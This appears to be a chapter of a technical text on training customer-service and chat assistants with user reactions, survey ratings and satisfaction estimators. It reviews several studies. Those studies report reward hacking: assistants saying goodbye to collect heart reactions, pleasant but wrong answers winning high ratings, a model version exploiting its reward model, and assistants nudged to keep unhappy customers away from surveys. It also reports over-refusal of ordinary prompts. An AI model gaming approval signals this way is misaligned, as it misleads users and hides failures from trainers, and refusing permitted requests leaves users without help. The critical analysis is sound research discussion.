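Most turns have no reference passages, but the user's reply often gives some indication of how the last turn went. Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, used these replies to train assistants on airline and retail tasks from τ-bench. Their simulated user gives each message a hidden label for what the user is doing. Confirming, ending the conversation or supplying requested information counts as +1. Asking for clarification, challenging a proposal or changing its mind counts as −1, and a vague message counts as 0.

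This score f goes to everything the assistant did since the user's previous message, including tool calls:

A = A(success) + 0.5 × (f − group mean) / group standard deviation

The group consists of the rollouts for the same task at the same turn number. The assistant never sees the labels.

The researchers trained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, running each size three times with the reaction credit and three times without it. Across nine test domains, the credit raised the average success rate from 34.7% to 40.6% for the smaller model and from 42.5% to 52.7% for the larger one. The gain appeared in all three pairs of runs at both sizes, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But averages of the reported scores show that most of the gain came from the two telecom domains.

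| Model | Domains | Success reward only | With reaction credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Two telecom domains | 30.3% | 47.4% |
| 8B | Seven others | 35.9% | 38.6% |
| 14B | Two telecom domains | 38.5% | 83.2% |
| 14B | Seven others | 43.7% | 44.0% |

Zhao and colleagues suggest that reactions are especially informative in telecom, where customers try each step on their own phone and report the result. This would explain a benefit from training on telecom tasks, but the reinforcement learning used only airline and retail tasks, so the model must have learned something from those that carried over. A comparison of two 14-billion-parameter models on the τ² version of telecom gives one clue. The model with reaction credit solved 73 tasks that the other failed, and in 68 of these the other had reached its error limit. In one example, the model without reaction credit kept trying to use tools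 that only the customer could operate.

As in the Edinburgh study, credit helped only when it reached the right step. In a single run with the smaller model, correctly placed credit gave an average success rate of 39.4%, compared with 34.7% without it. Moving each reaction by one turn lowered the rate to 33.9%, randomising the signs to 32.7%, and reversing them to 15.1%.

Users can still object to a correct answer or confirm a wrong one. In the headphones example, the customer who hears "14 days" may object (−1), while the four who hear "30 days, no problem" confirm (+1). The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.8, so the reactions give the correct answer an advantage of −2.0 and each wrong answer +0.5. At half weight, the advantages change as follows.

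| Reply | Success reward | Reaction credit at half weight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "14 days" | +2.0 | −1.0 | +1.0 |
| "30 days, no problem" | −0.5 | +0.25 | −0.25 |

The correct answer still scores higher, but the update is only half as strong. If the success check covers only the database, however, all five rollouts pass, and the assistant learns to say "30 days" from the reactions alone. Between 31% and 39% of the groups in the experiment had tied success scores. Zhao and colleagues limit the weight to 0.5 to reduce the risk of reward hacking, but in a tied group the limit only makes the wrong update smaller.

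The method also relies on labels from the simulated user. With real customers, a model would have to infer the reaction from the message. *EIBench* (2026), which trains models to manage a user's emotions, also depends on its simulator. The simulator updates the user's emotional state after each reply, and the change is the reward for that reply.

### Turning a conversation into single-turn problems

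A company with many recorded conversations can estimate the value of a reply from what happened afterwards. In *Aligning LLMs Toward Multi-Turn Conversational Outcomes Using Iterative PPO*, Jiang, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) propose this for an assistant at Meta that suggests messages to businesses talking with customers. The reward is 1 when the customer says they intend to do something the business wants, such as make a purchase, and 0 otherwise.

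The central quantity is Q(s, a), the total reward to expect if the assistant sends reply a in conversation s and then continues with its current policy. The procedure has four steps:

1. Use the current policy in real conversations and record them.
2. Label each reply with the discounted reward that followed it.
3. Train a model to predict this label from the conversation so far and the reply. Its predictions estimate Q.
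4. Train the policy with PPO on single replies, using the estimate of Q as the reward, and start again with the new policy.

With γ = 0.9 and a sale directly after the third reply, the three labels are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Even a pointless first reply gets almost as much credit as the others. The model can distinguish good replies from bad ones only by learning from many conversations. If 6% of customers buy after a question about how they will use the headphones and 4% buy after a generic greeting, its predictions will approach 0.06 and 0.04, ignoring the discount. CollabLLM estimates the same kind of value by simulating the next few turns, whereas this method needs no simulated user.

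Jiang and colleagues prove that improving single replies in this way improves the whole conversation. If the new policy's replies have at least as high an average Q as the old policy's in every state, its expected total reward is at least as high too. The proof uses a known identity:

V(new) − V(old) = 1/(1 − γ) × average of [Q(s, new reply) − Q(s, old reply)]

V is the expected total reward of a policy, Q is defined for the old policy, and the average is over the states the new policy reaches. If the difference in brackets averages at least zero in every state, the left side is also at least zero.

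This requires a good estimate of Q. If the estimate can be wrong by ε for any reply, an apparent improvement of up to 2ε may not be real. When one reply leads to a sale in 2.0% of conversations and another in 2.4%, errors of 0.2 percentage points can hide the difference. The estimate is also unreliable for replies that the old policy rarely produced. Jiang and colleagues suggest randomly varying the tone and length of replies while collecting data, but then the simple labels in step 2 no longer measure the original policy's value. Jiang and colleagues report no experimental results, so it is unclear how well the method works with noisy sales data.

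### Scaling turn and session rewards separately

Training can reward a sales assistant for each message as well as for the sale. Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) trained such an assistant at Meituan, a Chinese technology company, in *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL*. Each reply received up to 1 point for being close to a target length of 30 tokens and lost 2 points for repetitive or formulaic text. At the end, a session reward combined credit for the sale with deductions for false promises and other violations.

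Adding these rewards before scaling them can drown out the smaller one. If the turn-level advantages have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the session advantages one of 2, their sum has a standard deviation of about 2. After division, a reply that is one standard deviation better than average gains only 0.05 from the turn-level reward, while a session that is one standard deviation better gains 1. Yang and colleagues therefore scale them separately:

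A = (A_turn − mean) / σ_turn + (A_session − mean) / σ_session

They trained with PPO, using one network to estimate future turn-level rewards and another for the session reward.

| Training | Sales rate | Compliance score | Repetition between turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of example conversations | 22.23% | 59.11 | 35.87% |
| GRPO | 22.88% | 65.40 | 15.29% |
| Separate scaling | 24.44% | 66.72 | 2.71% |
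| Same method without separate scaling | 24.13% | 64.09 | 1.68% |
| Same method, single turns only | 21.64% | 60.09 | 41.75% |

The full method beat GRPO by 1.56 percentage points in sales, but removing the separate scaling lowered sales by only 0.31 points and slightly reduced repetition. Most of the improvement over GRPO must therefore have come from something else, perhaps the networks that estimate future rewards. Separate scaling had a clearer effect on compliance. Training on single turns led to fewer sales than imitation alone, which supports training on whole conversations.

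However, separate scaling can exaggerate small differences. If nearly all replies are close to the target length, σ_turn is small, and a difference of a few words can count as much as a sale. The designer can change the weights of the two parts, but the size of the original rewards no longer matters.

All the sales in the experiment were simulated, and a model judge decided whether the customer intended to buy. Yang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.97 between simulated and real sales rates across 50 combinations of product category and customer type. This correlation suggests that the simulator reflects which products sell to whom, but it doesn't show that talking to real customers in a way that works on simulated ones would also work.

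### When more frequent rewards do not help

More frequent rewards don't always improve training. In *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on text adventure games with rewards at three different frequencies. They used PPO and RLOO, which compares each rollout with the average of the others in its group. The untrained model completed 29% of the games.

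| Average steps per reward | Success with PPO | Success with RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| 10.22 (sparse) | 41% | 35% |
| 2.89 | 29% | 55% |
| 1.17 | 58% | 55% |

With PPO, rewards about every three steps left the model no better than before training, while both less frequent and more frequent rewards improved it. With RLOO, rewards about every three steps worked as well as the most frequent rewards. Wang and Ammanabrolu conclude that reward frequency has to suit the algorithm, and they warn that poorly designed intermediate rewards can mislead the policy. They report only one result for each combination of algorithm and reward frequency, so chance could explain part of the lower PPO result.

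The choice of what to reward can matter more than how often the model is rewarded. In the same study, a model with 8 billion parameters was trained with GRPO to fix software. Its success rate was 4% before training, 4.2% after training with a reward for passing the whole test suite, and 22% with a reward for the share of tests passed. When language models wrote the tests, the rate reached only 7.2% or 9.3%, depending on which model wrote them. Rewarding the share of tests passed gives partial credit for the result, as F1 does for an answer, but doesn't show which of the model's steps helped.

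Results for search agents are also mixed. According to Huang and colleagues, an earlier study by the Search-R1 researchers found only limited gains from intermediate retrieval rewards. A developer can check whether turn-level rewards are worthwhile by training a second model with the same credits assigned to the wrong turns. If the second model performs equally well, the rewards aren't identifying the useful steps, and a plain outcome reward would be simpler and harder to game.

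## Measuring customer satisfaction at the end of a dialogue

A survey score is an outcome reward, like exact match, but it depends on more than how the conversation went. There is a score only if the customer receives the survey and answers it, and the rating also depends on the survey's wording and timing. Most conversations end without a rating, so a trainer may also need a satisfaction estimator, a model that predicts how a customer would have rated a conversation.

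### What the question covers

*Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (Park, Cha and Rhim, 2018) studied a year of chats between customers and human agents at Samsung. The survey after each chat asked, "How would you rate your overall satisfaction with the chat?", with five options from "Very Dissatisfied" to "Very Satisfied". In the restaurant experiment by Su and colleagues, callers answered yes or no to "Did you find all the information you were looking for?" A customer who learns that he has only 14 days to return his headphones could answer yes to the restaurant question and still choose "Dissatisfied" in the Samsung survey.

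His overall rating combines his opinions of the answer, the assistant's manner and the returns policy, which the assistant can't change. Under GRPO, disappointment with the policy does no harm as long as every rollout states the policy correctly. Suppose four curt but correct answers get a 2, and a correct answer that also explains how to start the return gets a 3. Subtracting the group average removes the shared disappointment, and the more helpful answer gets an advantage of +2.0. If one of the four curt answers instead incorrectly says "30 days" and gets a 5, the more helpful answer's advantage falls to about +0.2, while the wrong answer gets +1.9.

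A company could ask customers about each aspect separately or have a model score each one. Hong and Potteiger (2026), in *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, tried the second approach on 8,880 support conversations at a consumer-goods firm, using their own company's software. GPT-4.1 read each conversation and scored overall satisfaction, the agent's handling, the outcome, the product and the customer's effort. The scores correlated with each other at 0.84 to 0.94, and combining them predicted the customer's own rating no better than the overall score alone. Perhaps customers who got a good outcome also tended to like the agent, or perhaps the model's scores all reflected one general assessment of the conversation. Either way, a trainer can't rely on such scores to distinguish a bad policy from a bad answer.

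The timing of the survey also affects the ratings. A survey a month later would record the disappointment of the customer who believed "30 days", but by then he might have forgotten the conversation, or he might rate the headphones instead of the conversation.

### Who replies

Suppose the shop's assistant has 1,000 conversations, and 600 of the customers are satisfied. The survey gets answers from 10% of the satisfied customers and 5% of the dissatisfied ones.

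| | Satisfied | Dissatisfied | Share satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| Survey replies | 60 | 20 | 75% |
| Replies if half of those 20 never get the survey | 60 | 10 | 86% |

The survey result is 15 percentage points too high. If ten unhappy customers don't get the survey, the result rises by another 11 points, although the service hasn't improved. Angry customers might miss the survey because the assistant transfers them to a telephone line that doesn't send one, or because they leave the chat before it appears.

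If satisfied customers reply k times as often as dissatisfied ones, the odds of satisfaction in the survey are k times the true odds. Here the true odds are 600 to 400, or 1.5, and k is 2, so the survey odds are 3, or 75% satisfied. The shop would need to know k to correct the result, but it can't calculate k from the replies because they don't show how the customers who didn't reply felt.

Collecting more ratings doesn't help. With 80 replies, the usual 95% margin of error is about 9.5 points either way. With 100,000 conversations and 8,000 replies it shrinks to about 1 point, but the result is still 75%. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019), which describes surveys at LinkedIn, defines non-response bias as the population mean minus the respondents' mean. For a response rate r, this equals

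bias = (1 − r) × (mean of non-respondents − mean of respondents)

In the example, r is 0.08 and 58.7% of the silent customers are satisfied, so the bias is 0.92 × (0.587 − 0.75) = −0.15.

Published response rates are often low. At Samsung, 16.2% of customers answered the survey. At the firm that Hong and Potteiger studied, about 6% of conversations had a rating, and the LinkedIn survey had a response rate of around 0.6%. LinkedIn members who were actively looking for a job replied more often than others and gave very different answers.

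Of the Samsung customers who replied to the survey, 45% were very satisfied and 14% very dissatisfied, and 79.7% gave a neutral or positive rating. Park and colleagues trained a neural network on the rated chats to recognise dissatisfied customers, then applied it to the unrated ones. It classified only 45.5% of the customers who didn't reply as neutral or satisfied. If these predictions are right, about 51% of all customers were neutral or satisfied, and they answered the survey almost four times as often as dissatisfied customers (25% against 7%). However, the researchers could check the network's accuracy only on customers who replied, and those who didn't may express themselves differently.

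Hong and Potteiger found a difference in the same direction. GPT-4.1's satisfaction scores averaged 3.62 out of 5 for conversations that customers had rated and about 2.9 for the rest. Their data includes both chats and telephone calls, so part of the gap may come from the channel.

The evidence is mixed. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of people who use AI chatbots, 81% of those who finished were daily users, compared with 29% of those who stopped early. Satisfaction with ChatGPT was similar, at 3.83 for those who finished and 3.50 for those who stopped early, and the difference was not statistically significant. But only 20 people who stopped early had rated ChatGPT, and all of them had started the survey, so we can't infer much from the comparison about people who never reply.

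Without any assumption about silent customers, the replies barely narrow the range of possible values for the true share of satisfied customers. In the shop example, that share would be 6% if all 920 silent customers were dissatisfied and 98% if all were satisfied.

### What silence is worth as a reward

A trainer has to decide what to do with the 920 conversations that have no rating. One option is to train only on the rated ones. The assistant then maximises satisfaction among customers who reply, so it is rewarded for anything that keeps unhappy customers away from the survey or presses happy customers to reply. If 20% of the satisfied customers replied instead of 10%, 120 of 140 replies would be positive, which is again 86%.

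The trainer could instead count silence as dissatisfaction. The average reward in the example is then 60/1,000, or 0.06, and losing ten replies from dissatisfied customers no longer changes it. But doubling the replies from satisfied customers doubles the reward, so the assistant has an even stronger incentive to ask for ratings. The assistant also gets a 0 for each of the 540 satisfied customers who stayed silent.

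A third option is to predict the missing ratings. The reward then covers every conversation, but it is only as accurate as the estimator.

### PARADISE

Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, proposed an early method for predicting satisfaction from measurable features of a conversation. The researchers, at AT&T, wanted to compare telephone systems that differed in both accuracy and efficiency, and they used customers' ratings to decide how much each should count:

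Performance = α·N(κ) − Σ wᵢ·N(cᵢ)

Here κ (kappa) measures task success, and each cᵢ is a cost, such as the number of utterances or the number of repairs, which are utterances that clear up misunderstandings. The weights α and wᵢ determine how much each part matters. N puts every quantity on the same scale by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, as GRPO does with rewards.

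To measure success, the designer lists the facts that the user and the system have to exchange. For a train enquiry, these are the departure city, the arrival city, the part of the day and the departure time. After the conversation, the evaluator compares the facts exchanged with the correct ones and computes

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

where P(A) is the share that agree and P(E) is the share that would agree by chance. In the paper's invented data, one system gets 79.5% of the facts right and chance agreement is 7.9%, so κ is about 0.78. A κ of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

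The weights come from a linear regression, which finds the values that best predict users' satisfaction ratings. Walker and colleagues illustrate this with 16 invented users of two systems. The regression gives

Performance = 0.40·N(κ) − 0.78·N(repairs)

The formula omits the number of utterances because it has a correlation of 0.91 with the number of repairs. System A is more accurate than system B, with an average κ of 0.83 against 0.66, but it has more repair utterances per conversation (27 against 10). The formula scores B higher on performance (+0.44 against −0.44) because B's users are happier. With so few users, the difference is not significant at the 5% level.

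Once the weights are known, the formula can predict satisfaction without further ratings. Su and colleagues note that later researchers also used it as a reward for training. The formula adds the separate effects of success and costs, so a repair lowers predicted satisfaction by the same amount whether or not the customer ends up with the right train. Like the automatic check in the restaurant experiment, it requires knowing what the customer wanted. Walker and colleagues warn against applying the weights to other systems or tasks without testing them there.

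In the data used to fit the formula, repairs may predict dissatisfaction because they follow misunderstandings. A policy trained on the formula can reduce repairs by understanding customers better, but also by never checking what it understood. The formula would reward fewer repairs in both cases, and if the policy never checks, the loss in κ might not outweigh that reward.

The review *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021) reports that developers now use PARADISE much less, because newer chatbots are too complex for it to assess well.

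### Asking only when the estimator is unsure

Su and colleagues trained their estimator and their telephone system at the same time. After each call, a recurrent neural network summarised the conversation as 64 numbers. A statistical model called a Gaussian process used these numbers to estimate the probability that the caller would rate the call a success, taking into account how uncertain the estimate was. After a short initial phase, the system asked the caller for a rating only if this probability was between 15% and 85%. Otherwise, it used the prediction as the reward.

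Over three training runs of 850 conversations each, the system asked for a rating in 454 conversations (18%). In the last 350 conversations of each run, callers reported success in 90.9% of cases, compared with 87.1% for a system trained on a rating from every caller. The researchers attribute the difference to careless ratings. Their model allows for errors, whereas the other system treated every rating as correct.

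The estimator was much better at recognising success than failure. It made predictions for 2,096 conversations. Callers considered 204 of them failures, and the estimator recognised only 52% of those. The remaining 98 or so earned the full 20 points for success. Few conversations failed as the system improved, so the estimator had few failures to learn from.

The method can also leave the estimator's mistakes in place. If the estimator wrongly predicts with high confidence that "30 days, no problem" leads to success, the system doesn't ask the caller, and the error goes uncorrected. Asking a small random sample of callers regardless of the prediction would reveal some of these errors. The callers in the experiment were paid, but ordinary customers can ignore the request, so asking fewer of them reduces the burden without removing non-response bias.

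### From a session rating to a score for each turn

In *Turn-Level User Satisfaction Estimation in E-commerce Customer Service* (2021), Liang, Takanobu and colleagues from Alibaba and Tsinghua University wanted to identify unhappy customers during a chat so that a human could take over. They had 1,294 conversations labelled as satisfying (840) or dissatisfying (454), but no ratings of individual turns.

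Their estimator predicts how much each turn raises or lowers satisfaction, and the sum of these changes is the score so far. For example, three turns with changes of +0.4, +0.3 and −0.9 give a score of −0.2. In training, the estimator scores one satisfying and one dissatisfying conversation, and receives a reward of +1 if the satisfying one gets the higher total and −1 if it doesn't. This is reinforcement learning with the estimator as the policy, and it lets the estimator learn scores for individual turns from labels on whole conversations.

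Given a random pair of complete conversations, one satisfying and one not, the estimator scored the satisfying one higher 85.9% of the time. It also did better than the alternatives when the researchers left out the last few turns, so it can serve as an early warning of dissatisfaction. The researchers had no ratings of single turns to compare with the changes in its score from turn to turn, and they did not use those changes to train an assistant.

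The estimator relied heavily on information that the assistant can't influence. Removing the text of the conversation lowered its accuracy only from 85.9% to 82.6%. Removing the type of request lowered it to 78.3%, and removing the number of other customers who had recently asked the same question lowered it to 79.1%. Knowing that refund requests usually end badly helps a manager decide where to send staff, but it doesn't help an assistant choose between two replies to the same refund request.

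### Language models as satisfaction estimators

Lin, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models*, developed a method called SPUR, which has GPT-4 write its own rubric:

1. GPT-4 reads conversations that users have rated and names up to three signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in each.
2. It condenses these into ten signs of satisfaction and ten of dissatisfaction.
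3. For a new conversation, it decides which signs are present and rates the effect of each from 1 to 10. The score is the sum for satisfaction minus the sum for dissatisfaction.

If a customer thanks the assistant (+7) and asks an interested follow-up question (+5) but had to rephrase his first question (−6), the score is 6. The method is easy to inspect, but it depends on what customers reveal in the chat. A customer who says "Great, thanks!" after hearing "30 days" clearly signals satisfaction.

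Lin and colleagues tested SPUR on 50,000 Bing Copilot conversations, labelled by users' own thumbs up or down, and on three smaller datasets labelled by other researchers. It was more accurate than earlier methods when few labelled examples were available. A reward model of the kind used in reinforcement learning from human feedback was a poor substitute. They point out that such models usually learn from people who took no part in the conversation.

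SPUR seems less suited to estimating satisfaction with single messages. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) found that both SPUR and GPT-4 prompted with a few examples did relatively poorly at this.

High accuracy can also be misleading when most customers are satisfied. *CAUSE*, a study of how well estimators recognise dissatisfaction, observes that the usual benchmarks consist mostly of dialogues with satisfied customers. If 85% of customers are satisfied, an estimator that always predicts satisfaction is right 85% of the time but identifies none of the dissatisfied customers.

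### Model judges and users' own ratings

*Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared model judges with the people who had taken part in the conversations. In the full dataset, 115 Chinese speakers, many of them students, planned recipes, gifts, trips and courses of study with an assistant. After each conversation, they rated every reply from 1 to 5. The test covered 6,474 replies to 90 of these people.

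Model judges that saw only the conversation gave scores that correlated with users' ratings at 0.13 to 0.21. The researchers then gave the judge a summary of how the same user had rated replies in other tasks, including how often they gave each score and what separated a 3 from a 4. Adding this summary and adjusting the judge's scores to the user's past distribution of ratings raised the correlation to 0.36. Copying the user's rating of a similar earlier reply gave 0.33, so much of the improvement could come from knowing how strictly someone rates. Copying was much worse at finding dissatisfied turns, with an F1 of 0.24 against 0.37.

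These judges used Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model. In a separate test with 20 users, replacing it with GPT-5.4-mini raised the correlation from 0.34 to 0.42. The study's version of SPUR reached only 0.13, but Lin and colleagues had chosen GPT-4 for SPUR because smaller models struggled to score the rubric items. On another dataset, where users gave one rating per conversation, the best version of the new judge had a correlation of 0.28 with those ratings.

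Hong and Potteiger report much closer agreement, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between GPT-4.1's overall score and customers' own ratings in 385 chats. Whole support conversations may be easier to judge than single replies, because a customer whose problem is unsolved often says so. In the Chinese data, 84% of the ratings were a 4 or a 5, and correlations tend to be lower when most scores are alike.

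Even with a correlation of 0.65, the model's rating differed from the customer's by two points or more in 83 chats, about one in five. Leaving these chats out raises the correlation to 0.91, but removing the largest disagreements would raise it for any estimator, and a trainer can't identify them without the customer's rating.

| Estimator | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Labels for whole conversations | 85.9% of random pairs in the right order |
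| GPT-4.1, Hong and Potteiger | Customers' ratings of 385 chats | Rank correlation 0.65 |
| Judges without user history, Wang and colleagues | Users' ratings of 6,474 replies | Correlation 0.13 to 0.21 |
| Judge with user history, Wang and colleagues | The same ratings | Correlation 0.36 |

Agreement between human raters gives some idea of how well outsiders can judge a user's satisfaction from a transcript. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two paid annotators each judged which dialogue in 175 pairs had the more satisfied user, or called a tie. They agreed with each other 47.4% of the time (κ = 0.19) and with two model judges 59.0% of the time (κ = 0.34). Part of the disagreement came from ties, which the annotators chose in 22% of their ratings and the judges rarely chose. Without ties, the annotators agreed with each other 65.1% of the time and with the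 judges 76.3%.

None of these annotators had taken part in the dialogues, so the comparison only tests how well the judges match other outsiders. It does not show that the judges are at least as good as people, though a developer could read it that way. When the label is a customer's own rating, no second person could say how satisfied that customer was.

### Errors that average out and errors the assistant can influence

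An estimator that is often wrong about single conversations can still give a good average. Suppose its errors have a standard deviation of 1.2 points and are unrelated to the assistant's behaviour. Over 1,000 independent conversations, the error of the average is typically about 0.04 points (1.2/√1,000). During training, such errors make the updates noisier but don't push the policy in a particular direction. But if the estimator overrates confident wrong answers by half a point, adding more conversations doesn't reduce that error, and every update favours those answers.

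| Source of error | Can the assistant influence it? |
|---|---|
| The customer is in a bad mood | Hardly |
| The customer never gives a 5 | No |
| The parcel arrived late | No |
| Frustrated customers leave before the survey | Yes |
| The assistant asks for a rating only after a "thank you" | Yes |
| A pleasant wrong answer gets a high rating | Yes |

The errors the assistant can't influence average out only if the conversations are comparable. If the shop introduces a new version of its assistant in December, when many parcels arrive late, the new version will look worse than it is. Assigning customers to the two versions at random solves this but doesn't correct the errors the assistant can influence, because these may differ between the versions.

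The shop can reduce the errors the assistant can influence by having separate software run the survey. This software can choose customers at random when the conversation starts and send them the survey even if they leave early or end up on the telephone. The shop should also track the response rate for each version of the assistant. If the share of satisfied replies rises from 75% to 86% while the number of replies falls from 80 to 70, the shop should check whether fewer unhappy customers are replying.

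It can also phone a random sample of the customers who didn't respond, as it would to check its resolution records. If 59 out of 100 say they were satisfied, the estimate for all customers is 0.08 × 0.75 + 0.92 × 0.59, or about 60%, with a margin of error of roughly 9 points. This works only if nearly everyone in the sample answers the phone, since otherwise the calls have a non-response problem too.

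## What training on user approval has produced

An assistant can influence the errors in a satisfaction score, for example by giving pleasant wrong answers that users rate highly. Meta and OpenAI have trained assistants partly on users' reactions, and their reports describe some of the errors that affected the training.

### Heart reactions at Meta

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's general assistant, Meta AI, partly on the heart emojis users gave its replies. About 0.1% of replies receive one. The researchers preferred hearts to thumbs because hearts were more strongly correlated with new users coming back. When a user's share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for the same increase in thumbs up. This is only a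 correlation, and people who already like the assistant may both give more hearts and return more often.

The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies, labelled 1 if the user gave a heart and 0 if not. They raised the share of replies with hearts in this data to 10% because the real share was too small to learn from easily. Given a random pair of replies, one with a heart and one without, the reward model scored the one with the heart higher 85% of the time.

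They then trained three versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. For each prompt, the model wrote several replies and learned from the one with the highest reward. All three versions used reward models for helpfulness and safety, weighted 0.7 and 0.3. The reward model for hearts had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the version. Each reward model had its own set of prompts, so the helpfulness model didn't directly score the replies that the heart model rewarded. They randomly assigned users to the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

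| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

The gain at the lower weight is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 7 to 187 extra hearts per million replies. The calculation also assumes the prompts are independent, although one person may have sent many of them. The gain at the higher weight is much clearer, with an interval of 187 to 374 extra hearts.

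Replies became more cheerful but not longer, and both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. The rate of hearts rose most in role play, relationship support and casual chat. Han and colleagues consider helpfulness largely maintained, but it fell by 0.25 points in the version with the higher weight on hearts. On the usual scale for reward models, this means that annotators would prefer the original version's reply about 56% of the time.

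### Why farewells earned hearts

Users often gave a heart as they were leaving. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to have a heart as the average message. The farewell came at the end of a conversation that had gone well for other reasons. A reward model learns which replies tend to get hearts, not why, so it can score a farewell highly anywhere in a conversation. In one example, a user greeted the assistant, and a version trained on hearts answered that it had been nice chatting. When a user typed gibberish, the version with the higher weight said goodbye turn after turn.

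*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) treats such a reaction as the joint result of liking a reply and deciding to react to it. For hearts, this gives

P(heart) = P(user likes the reply) × P(user reacts, if they like it)

Suppose users like 60% of ordinary replies and 60% of farewells, but give a heart to one in 600 of the ordinary replies they like and one in 300 of the farewells they like. Then 0.1% of ordinary replies and 0.2% of farewells get a heart. Labelling every reply without a heart as 0 hides the fact that users like both kinds equally.

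However, farewells explain only a small part of the rise in hearts. At the higher weight, about 21 more replies per thousand contained "bye". If each was twice as likely as an average reply to earn a heart, they added about 2% to the number of hearts, which rose 28% in total. Much of the rest probably came from the warmer tone.

Some people may prefer a warmer assistant, and they do benefit from one. But Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual replies. It might well score "Good news, you have 30 days! Enjoy your headphones!" above a plain, correct "14 days".

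### Engagement and satisfaction

Another team at Meta decided against using such signals directly in reinforcement learning. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team's goal was engagement, or how much people use a product. They measured its breadth, the average share of periods in which a user is active, and its depth, the average amount of activity among active users.

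Suppose ten people have access to a character for a week. Five never use it, and the other five each use it on two days and send 20 messages in total. If breadth counts days and depth counts messages, breadth is 10 of 70 possible user-days, or 14%, and depth is 20.

Both measures can be high when users are not satisfied. A customer who needs six messages to learn the returns period is more engaged than one who needs one, and probably less satisfied. The two goals can also conflict. Users often send hearts as they leave, and training on hearts made Meta AI close conversations and ask fewer questions. One of the signals Nie and colleagues tried was whether the user writes again within ten minutes, which favours replies that keep the conversation going.

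In their system, most of the reward came from a model of trained annotators' preferences. They found four biases that make models of user signals easy to exploit in reinforcement learning:

- Feedback comes late. Users often give no thumbs up to an early clarifying question but do give one to the final answer, so the reward model prefers long answers to questions.
- Thumbs up are common at the end of a conversation, where people thank and flatter each other.
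- The ratio of positive to negative reactions varies between, for example, romantic role play and image requests. A reward model can therefore make good predictions by recognising the type of conversation instead of judging the reply.
- The reward model pays too much attention to the user's mood in earlier turns and too little to the quality of the last reply.

Under GRPO, a bonus for a cheerful user or a popular type of conversation cancels out if all the replies in a group continue the same conversation. But a reply could still earn a bonus by changing the conversation to a popular type, for example by turning an image request into romantic role play.

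Nie and colleagues therefore used two user signals, continuing the conversation and giving a thumbs up, only to help select replies for the model to imitate.

### When the reward model and users disagreed

Nie and colleagues tested each new version for seven days on randomly assigned users. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

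Version 12 was the exception. In the live test, breadth hardly changed (+0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%. On conversations from user traffic, the reward model had scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with the 50 to 65% that was normal for successful versions. On conversations from internal testing, the figure was only 43.7%. The researchers concluded that the model had learned to exploit the reward model on the kind of conversations used in training. Version 12 also used far more emojis than earlier versions, but so did version 11, which raised depth by 18.2%, so emojis alone can't explain the failure.

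The researchers now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat 65% as the limit, which is a rule of thumb from a small number of releases. Version 12 is also not a clean test of training on user signals, because annotators' preferences supplied most of the reward. Nie and colleagues still cite it as one reason for not training directly on those signals.

The project as a whole weakened the model's performance on tasks other than conversation. Version 7, the last before the public launch, scored 50.5% on a mathematics benchmark and 66.6% on a programming benchmark, while the Llama model used for comparison scored 68.0% and 86.0%.

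### Failures that raters miss

Trained annotators are also an imperfect standard. Nie and colleagues had three annotators compare the same pairs of replies. Their best reward model of one type agreed with a randomly chosen annotator only about 60% of the time, rising to about 71% on pairs where all three annotators made the same choice.

Live conversations also revealed problems in the annotators' data. Some users wrote in Hindi and got answers in English, and the reward model was biased towards the English answers. After the researchers added examples based on these failures, replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5% on a set of difficult cases. Over the whole project, unnecessary refusals on prompts from user traffic fell from over 20% to under 5%. These corrections relied on reading and annotating real conversations, which a company can do without using users' approval as a reward.

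Approval ratings can also help a company decide which version of its assistant to release. For ten versions of Meta AI that had not been trained on hearts, Han and colleagues compared the reward model's average score on a fixed set of prompts with the change in hearts in live tests. The correlation was 0.95. The 95% confidence interval is wide, roughly 0.80 to 0.99, because there were only ten versions, but even the lower end is high enough to be useful. The company can use the score to spot a version that users will probably like less before any of them try it.

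Once training had optimised the score, it predicted the size of the gain in live hearts less accurately. The score rose by 18% at the lower weight, where hearts rose by 9.7%, and by 33% at the higher weight, where hearts rose by 28%. It still ranked the versions correctly by hearts, but choosing by hearts alone would have meant picking the version with the most farewells and the lowest helpfulness score.

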